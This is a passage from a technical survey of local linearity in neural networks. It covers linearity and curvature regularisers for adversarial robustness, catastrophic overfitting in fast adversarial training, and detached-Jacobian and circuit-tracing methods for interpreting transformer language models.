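Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, made the MNIST network hard to attack but gave no proof of its robustness. Exact verification slows down when many ReLUs could be either on or off within the perturbation limit, and MMR made proofs possible by reducing the number of such ReLUs. Checking 1,000 MNIST images took almost 2,000 minutes for an ordinary network and certified almost none. For networks trained with MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes and gave a definite answer for at least 99.3% of the images.

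Croce and colleagues also tried penalising only short distances to the decision boundary. For a one-layer MNIST network, the average distance they could guarantee fell from 0.69 to 0.35, but the average size of the changes found by an attack stayed at 1.69. Across the other networks, neither version consistently forced attacks to make larger changes to the input. Enlarging the linear regions therefore made robustness easier to prove but did not reliably increase it.

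On traffic signs, MMR made it possible to calculate the exact distance for over 99% of test images in a one-layer network, but for none in a convolutional network. Checked against the exact distances, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a change at least 10% larger than necessary for 18.5% of the images, so relying on the attack would overstate the network's robustness.

### When a small gradient hides a steep loss

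Gradient obfuscation occurs when the loss is flat or misleading at the input but steep nearby, so methods that rely on the gradient miss adversarial examples. Suppose that near x = 0 the loss is

ℓ(x) = 0.1 + 0.01x + ReLU(−100(x + 0.05)).

At x = 0 the slope is 0.01, so a fast gradient sign step of 0.1 moves x to the right and raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.101. A step of the same size to the left would raise it to 5.099. The gradient and the local map are both correct, but the map is exact only until x = −0.05. A sensitivity measure based on the slope alone therefore overstates the network's robustness. The region margin shows that the slope is only guaranteed to predict the change in loss for steps of up to 0.05.

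One-step attacks can also overstate the robustness of ordinary networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel. The classifier labelled 38% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but only 0.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient at each step and keeps the change within the limit.

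Adversarial training can make the loss more nonlinear if the attack used in training is weak. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with different numbers of steps. The loss around training images was extremely nonlinear in the networks trained with one or two steps, and much closer to linear in those trained with four or sixteen. The one-step and two-step networks had about 84% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under a strong attack. Accuracy under the strong attack was 45.9% with four training steps and 46.1% with sixteen.

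Checking for obfuscation requires an attack that does not depend on a single gradient. The attack can take more steps from several random starting points, or estimate directions from output values instead of gradients. A large fall in accuracy under either method suggests that the gradient at the image was misleading.

### Penalising the linearisation error

Qin and colleagues train against nonlinearity directly. For an input x with loss ℓ, they define the local linearity measure as the largest error of the linear approximation in the perturbation set:

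γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Adding and subtracting δ·∇ℓ(x) then bounds the change in loss:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The example network shows how this works, with its output in place of the loss. At (2, 1) with ε = 0.3, the whole perturbation set lies in one region, so γ is 0. With ε = 0.5, the largest error is at (1.5, 1.5), where the local map predicts 0 but the output is 1, so γ is 1. The gradient term is at most 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so the bound on the change in output is 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. The largest actual change is 4.5.

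Their training objective, the local linearity regulariser or LLR, penalises both terms of the bound:

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the change at which the linear approximation is worst and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. Finding δ* takes gradient steps, as an attack does, but far fewer are enough. Training with two steps and only the linearity penalty gave 44.5% accuracy under the strong CIFAR-10 attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. With one step it gave only 1.6%, so the linearity penalty does not prevent obfuscation when the search for δ* is too weak.

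For ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained a 152-layer residual network and compared it with adversarial training.

| Radius | Training | Steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At the smaller radius, LLR was better on both measures, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 specialised processors. At the larger radius, it lost 13 points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness.

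The 47% was a record in 2019, but it was measured on only the first 1,000 test images. It may also be too high, because the strongest attack used on CIFAR-10, which targets each wrong class in turn, was too slow to run with 1,000 classes. The network used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), instead of ReLU because the method assumes a smooth loss. It therefore has no linear regions, and the result concerns approximate rather than exact linearity.

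### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already linked robustness to the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes. Suppose the loss must rise by c to change the decision, its gradient has length g, and its largest curvature in any direction is ν. If a quadratic function describes the loss well, the distance to a wrong decision is at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

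With c = 1 and g = 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches zero, and falls to 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12. A larger gradient also shortens the distance.

Second derivatives at a point would miss the kinks of a ReLU network, so their regulariser, CURE, compares gradients a finite distance h apart:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂².

Here z has length 1 and points along the sign of the gradient, where curvature tends to be high. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255 rose from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for published adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also attacked a larger CURE network without using gradients. This attack was less successful than PGD, so they found no sign of gradient obfuscation.

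Later work has controlled curvature through the architecture. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, where longer adversarial training worsens performance on attacked test images. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises a guaranteed upper bound on the whole network's curvature. This bound needs smooth activations, because the derivative of a ReLU jumps at zero.

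### The collapse of single-step training

Adversarial training with one FGSM step is much faster than with PGD. If the loss gradient is constant over the perturbation set, this single step also finds the worst perturbation exactly. However, the training itself can make the gradient vary over the set.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed such a run on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network withstands the attack used in training but fails against others. They observed it even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters.

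Earlier researchers had delayed the collapse by starting each FGSM step from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this works because the random start shortens the average change to the input, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. The earlier researchers had thought that the variety of examples helped. Reducing the ordinary step from 8/255 to 7/255, without random starts, gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, nearly the same as the 45.6% from random starts. Random starts raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy collapsed to 0%.

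Gradient alignment measures linearity as the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point in the perturbation set. For the gradients (5, −4) and (3, 0), the cosine is 0.78. Alignment is 1 whenever the gradient's direction is constant, even if its length changes, so high alignment alone does not limit the change in loss. The measure suits FGSM, which uses the signs of the gradient's components and ignores its length. The GradAlign regulariser penalises low alignment during training. It prevented FGSM training from collapsing at the radii tested and brought its results close to those of 10-step PGD training, but it requires extra gradient computations.

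*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the error of the linear approximation and adjusts the step size. More recent work puts less weight on forcing the loss to be linear. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use the measured nonlinearity to choose the size of the attack step. Let g be the gradient before the step, s its signs and g′ the gradient after the step. They compute

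v = s·g′ / ‖g‖₁

and allow a maximum step of 0.02/(1 − v), capped at twice the radius. A constant gradient gives v = 1 and the full cap, which is 0.063 at a radius of 8/255. If the gradient changes from (5, −4) to (3, 0), v is 1/3 and the maximum step falls to 0.03. The method keeps a running average of v and draws each pixel's step at random up to the maximum. Training already computes nearly everything needed for both gradients, so the extra cost is negligible.

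Teymourian and colleagues tested fast methods with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack at 8/255. PathMNIST contains small medical images, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5%, 0.4% | 16.0%, 0.0% |
| N-FGSM (larger random starts) | 74.9%, 1.9% | 49.4%, 15.5% |
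| AAER (penalises abnormal attacked examples) | 81.4%, 1.9% | 48.3%, 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9%, 35.5% | 57.3%, 18.6% |

The ImageNet-100 results are not directly comparable with the 47% from 2019, which was measured with a smaller radius, a much larger network and a different attack. They do show that fast training still leaves most images vulnerable at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout, which suggests that the loss was already close enough to linear. The medical images exposed failures that CIFAR-10 did not. ELLE, a 2024 method that encourages local linearity, stayed robust on them but needed much more computation or memory.

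Teymourian and colleagues still use multi-step adversarial training as an upper reference for fast methods. Comparisons among fast methods have often mixed different architectures, training schedules and data, so *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) runs more than twenty of these methods under identical settings.

### What greater linearity costs

Linearity penalties usually lower clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, CURE lowered it from 94.9% to 81.2%, and MMR lowered a smaller network's accuracy from 75.4% to 65.4%. Adversarial training causes a similar and sometimes larger drop. It gave 79.4% on the same network that reached 81.2% with CURE. The linearity penalties save computation only compared with multi-step adversarial training, and all of them take longer than ordinary training.

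Larger linear regions also restrict what the network can represent. Inside one region every logit is affine, so the logits halfway between two images are the averages of theirs. If the network assigns both images to class A, it must also assign every point on the line between them to class A. In Lee and colleagues' network with 97% accuracy, some regions contained digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7, so a single affine map had to separate them.

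### Does linearity cause robustness?

Adversarial training makes the loss more linear as a side effect, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces near the data in robustly trained networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed CURE to test whether linearity causes robustness or results from it. CURE penalises changes in the gradient without training on attacked images. It still raised robustness from 0% to 36.3%, so they concluded that low curvature causes robustness.

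The experiment does not separate a stable gradient from a small one, though. Inside a linear region the logits have no curvature, so all the curvature of the loss comes from the way it depends on the logits. For the two-class loss log(1 + e^(−f)), the curvature along the gradient is

p(1 − p)‖∇f‖₂²,

where p is the probability of the correct class. At the same output, doubling the network's gradient quadruples the curvature of the loss. Penalising that curvature therefore also pushes the network towards smaller gradients. Qin and colleagues prove a related bound for the usual classification loss: when a quadratic approximation holds and the correct class has a reasonable probability, a small γ forces |δ·∇ℓ| to be small too.

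Their ImageNet results suggest that the gradient's size matters separately from γ. Penalising γ alone gave 41.3% accuracy under attack, and adding the gradient term raised it to 47.0%.

The evidence for a causal role is stronger in single-step training, where nonlinearity makes the training attack miss the most damaging input changes. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) calls local nonlinearity the intrinsic cause of catastrophic overfitting. However, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Penalising nonlinearity is thus one way to keep single-step training working.

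## Linearising transformers and other networks with smooth activations

The slope of a ReLU equals the ratio of its output to its input, because both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Smooth activations and the other nonlinear steps of a transformer lack this property, so these networks have two different linearisations. One gives the response to a small change in the input, and the other expresses the output as a matrix times the input, with no constant term.

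### The tangent and the line through the origin

Suppose a unit with a smooth activation g has the weighted sum z₀. The tangent there is

g′(z₀)z + [g(z₀) − g′(z₀)z₀].

Srinivas and Fleuret call the constant in brackets an implicit bias, and adding it to the network's other biases extends their full-gradient identity to smooth activations. The other choice is the line from the origin through the same point,

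(g(z₀)/z₀)z,

which has a quotient as its slope and needs no constant.

For ReLU the implicit bias is zero and the two lines coincide. They differ for Swish, an activation common in language models:

Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so it acts as a gradual version of the ReLU's switch. Unit 4 of the example network has a weighted sum of −2 at (2, 1). The table shows what both lines would be for that unit if it used Swish.

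| | Slope | Constant | At z = −2 | At z = −1.9 | At z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish itself | | | −0.238 | −0.247 | 0 |
| Tangent at −2 | −0.091 | −0.420 | −0.238 | −0.247 | −0.420 |
| Quotient line | 0.119 | 0 | −0.238 | −0.226 | 0 |

Both lines reproduce the output at −2. When z rises to −1.9, Swish falls by 0.009, as the tangent predicts, but the quotient line rises by 0.012. The quotient slope has the wrong sign for every z below −1.28, because Swish decreases there while the quotient slope, which is the sigmoid of z, is always positive. However, the quotient line exactly predicts the 0.238 rise in output for the larger change from −2 to zero, whereas the tangent predicts a fall.

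The two slopes differ by z·sigmoid′(z), the product-rule term that is zero for a ReLU mask. The difference is only 0.03 at z = 5, but it matters for moderate sums. With Swish in all four units, the example network's gradient at (2, 1) is (5.44, −4.36). Quotient slopes give (4.69, −3.67) instead, which understates the sensitivities to the two inputs by 14% and 16%.

### Why gradient × input fails in a transformer

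A transformer language model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors.

Many of these steps multiply or divide by a quantity that depends on the input. Mehri and colleagues prove that if gradient × input plus the bias contributions equals the output for each of two functions, the same sum equals twice the output for their product and zero for their quotient. For example, x · x has gradient × input 2x², which is twice its output, while x/x always equals 1 and has gradient × input 0.

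Normalisation behaves like the quotient. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13). Lengthening the input doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian times the input is zero although the output is not. Language models usually normalise again just before computing the logits. Gradient × input at the last residual-stream vector is therefore close to zero whatever the logits are, and almost the whole output is implicit bias.

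### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies the quotient idea to a whole model to get a matrix that reproduces its output. He writes each nonlinear step as A(x)x, holds A(x) at its value for the given text, and differentiates only the remaining x. PyTorch's detach command marks A(x) as constant during differentiation, which changes the derivative but not the model's output.

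Golden holds the denominator of a normalisation step constant. With the denominator fixed at its value for the input (3, 4), the step multiplies every vector by 0.283. This gives the right output for (3, 4), but doubling the input then doubles the output, which doesn't happen in the original step.

In Swish, he holds the sigmoid constant, which leaves the quotient line. The GELU activation in Google's Gemma 3 models is also z times a smooth gate, and he treats it the same way. Meta's Llama 3 models use SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx. He freezes the entire Swish(Wx) branch, so only Zx varies with the input.

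An attention block computes a weighted average of value vectors, one for each position it can draw on. Each value vector is a matrix times the input at its position. To get the weights, the block compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each of those positions, then applies a softmax. Golden freezes the weights and differentiates through the values. In a toy case, two positions hold the numbers 3 and 0. The softmax of these numbers gives weights of 0.953 and 0.047, so the average is 2.858. With these weights frozen, raising the second number to 0.1 would add 0.005 to the average. But the true average falls by 0.009, because the softmax shifts weight from the first position to the second.

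Many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers, so no constant is left over. The output vector y for a text with embeddings xᵢ is then

y = Σ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ,

where Jᵢ⁺, the detached Jacobian for token i, depends on the whole text but multiplies only that token's embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns.

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error of the reconstruction was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Computing all the matrices for eight tokens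 took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B on one GPU.

These errors shrink as numerical precision increases because the equality is algebraic. They show that the code freezes the right quantities, but they don't measure how the model responds to changes in its input. In the same test, the ordinary Jacobian times the input was far from the output. This is expected because that product leaves out the implicit biases, and the ordinary Jacobian is still the correct derivative.

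### Many matrices reproduce the same output

Matching the output at a single input is a weak requirement on a matrix. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix

yxᵀ/‖x‖²

sends x exactly to y. It has rank one and contains no information about the network beyond x and y. What the detached Jacobian reveals about a model therefore comes from the way Golden builds it, and other reasonable rules give different matrices.

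In SwiGLU, for example, Golden freezes one branch, while Mehri and colleagues keep both and halve their derivatives. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6, freezing x₁ gives contributions of 0 from x₁ and 6 from x₂, while halving the derivatives gives 3 from each. Both sets of contributions sum to the output, but neither method gives the true gradient, (3, 2).

The same caution applies to the low rank that Golden reports. He measures it by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so a single direction dominates. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 can still have many weaker directions. For example, one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.3 give a stable rank of 1.09. How much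 a direction adds to the output for a given input also depends on how well that input aligns with that direction.

Golden translates the leading singular vectors into words by finding the tokens whose vectors they most resemble. For Llama 3.2 3B, which continues the Marin text with "most", the output-side vectors decode to "most" and other plausible continuations such as "first". The input-side vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear connection to the text. He repeats the analysis at intermediate layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers give unintelligible tokens. Later layers give general words about bridges, then place names around San Francisco, and finally "Golden", the word this model predicts.

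Golden also used a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to steer other texts. At one intermediate layer, he multiplied the new text's vectors by this matrix and mixed the result with the layer's normal output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures meaning. But he shows only one example for each of three models, and a matrix with one dominant direction would push almost any text towards the same few words.

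### An account of one output

Golden says that the match holds only at the input itself, and that the detached Jacobian becomes extremely different a short distance away in embedding space. He calls these models pointwise linear rather than piecewise linear, and Arcadia Science makes the same distinction between language models and ReLU networks. The matrix does not stay exact on any region around the input, so it has no region margin.

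He considers this less serious for language models because real inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, so there is no need to explore the space between them. But replacing one word with another is a large jump in embedding space and changes the attention weights, gates and denominators that the matrix holds fixed. The detached Jacobian can be used to describe how each token contributed to this output under stated freezing rules, but it does not predict the output for a different text, or even the direction in which a small change to an embedding would move the output.

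Frozen derivatives can still help rank inputs by importance. Mehri and colleagues tested them on ViT-B, an image transformer. They hid parts of each image in order of estimated importance and scored the loss of accuracy, with higher scores for better rankings. Freezing raised the average score over four datasets from 37.0 to 38.1 for gradient × input, and from 48.1 to 62.8 for FullGrad+, which combines contributions from every layer. On a set of medical X-rays, freezing lowered the gradient × input score from 25.5 to 21.6. Hiding part of an image is a large change, so a method can do well on this test without correctly describing the effects of small changes.

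### Tracing circuits with attention frozen

Freezing also lets researchers trace how one internal part of a language model affects another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using units called features. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital". With its MLPs replaced by the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts.

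For one chosen prompt, they correct the remaining errors by adding constants, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. This local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. Each feature still has its own threshold, but its input is now a linear function of the earlier features. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

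A = a_s w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to a_s in the frozen model. A feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt to the logits.

The constants act as an effective bias. Error terms enter the graph as nodes without inputs, so their contributions remain unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating transformers, also keeps reconstruction errors in the graph as source nodes. It combines constants, such as biases and the fixed part of the frozen attention pathway, into one effective bias for each target feature and leaves it out of the decomposition. Each graph accounts for one feature at one position and one step of image generation.

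Freezing attention leaves out part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph shows paths to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". They suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the model attends. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also notes that the direct effects in the frozen model are exact but omit any effect on the attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes attention and normalisation to trace circuits in Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text.

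### Testing the frozen model against interventions

An attribution graph describes the frozen model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers build a graph and then set features to chosen values.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

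They also found that, across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. That is good enough to suggest which interventions to try, but not to replace them. In their perturbation experiments they kept the attention patterns at the original values, so they could not have detected effects like the one they suspect for "National".

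Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation. This overstates the similarity, because a first-order Taylor expansion matches a function's slope as well as its value, and freezing attention removes part of the slope.

In the most direct test, the researchers made the same change in the frozen and original models and compared the effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The frozen model got the sizes of the effects wrong much more than their directions, and the researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a larger vector is divided by a larger denominator, which limits its effect on later layers. When the denominator is frozen, the whole increase passes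 through.
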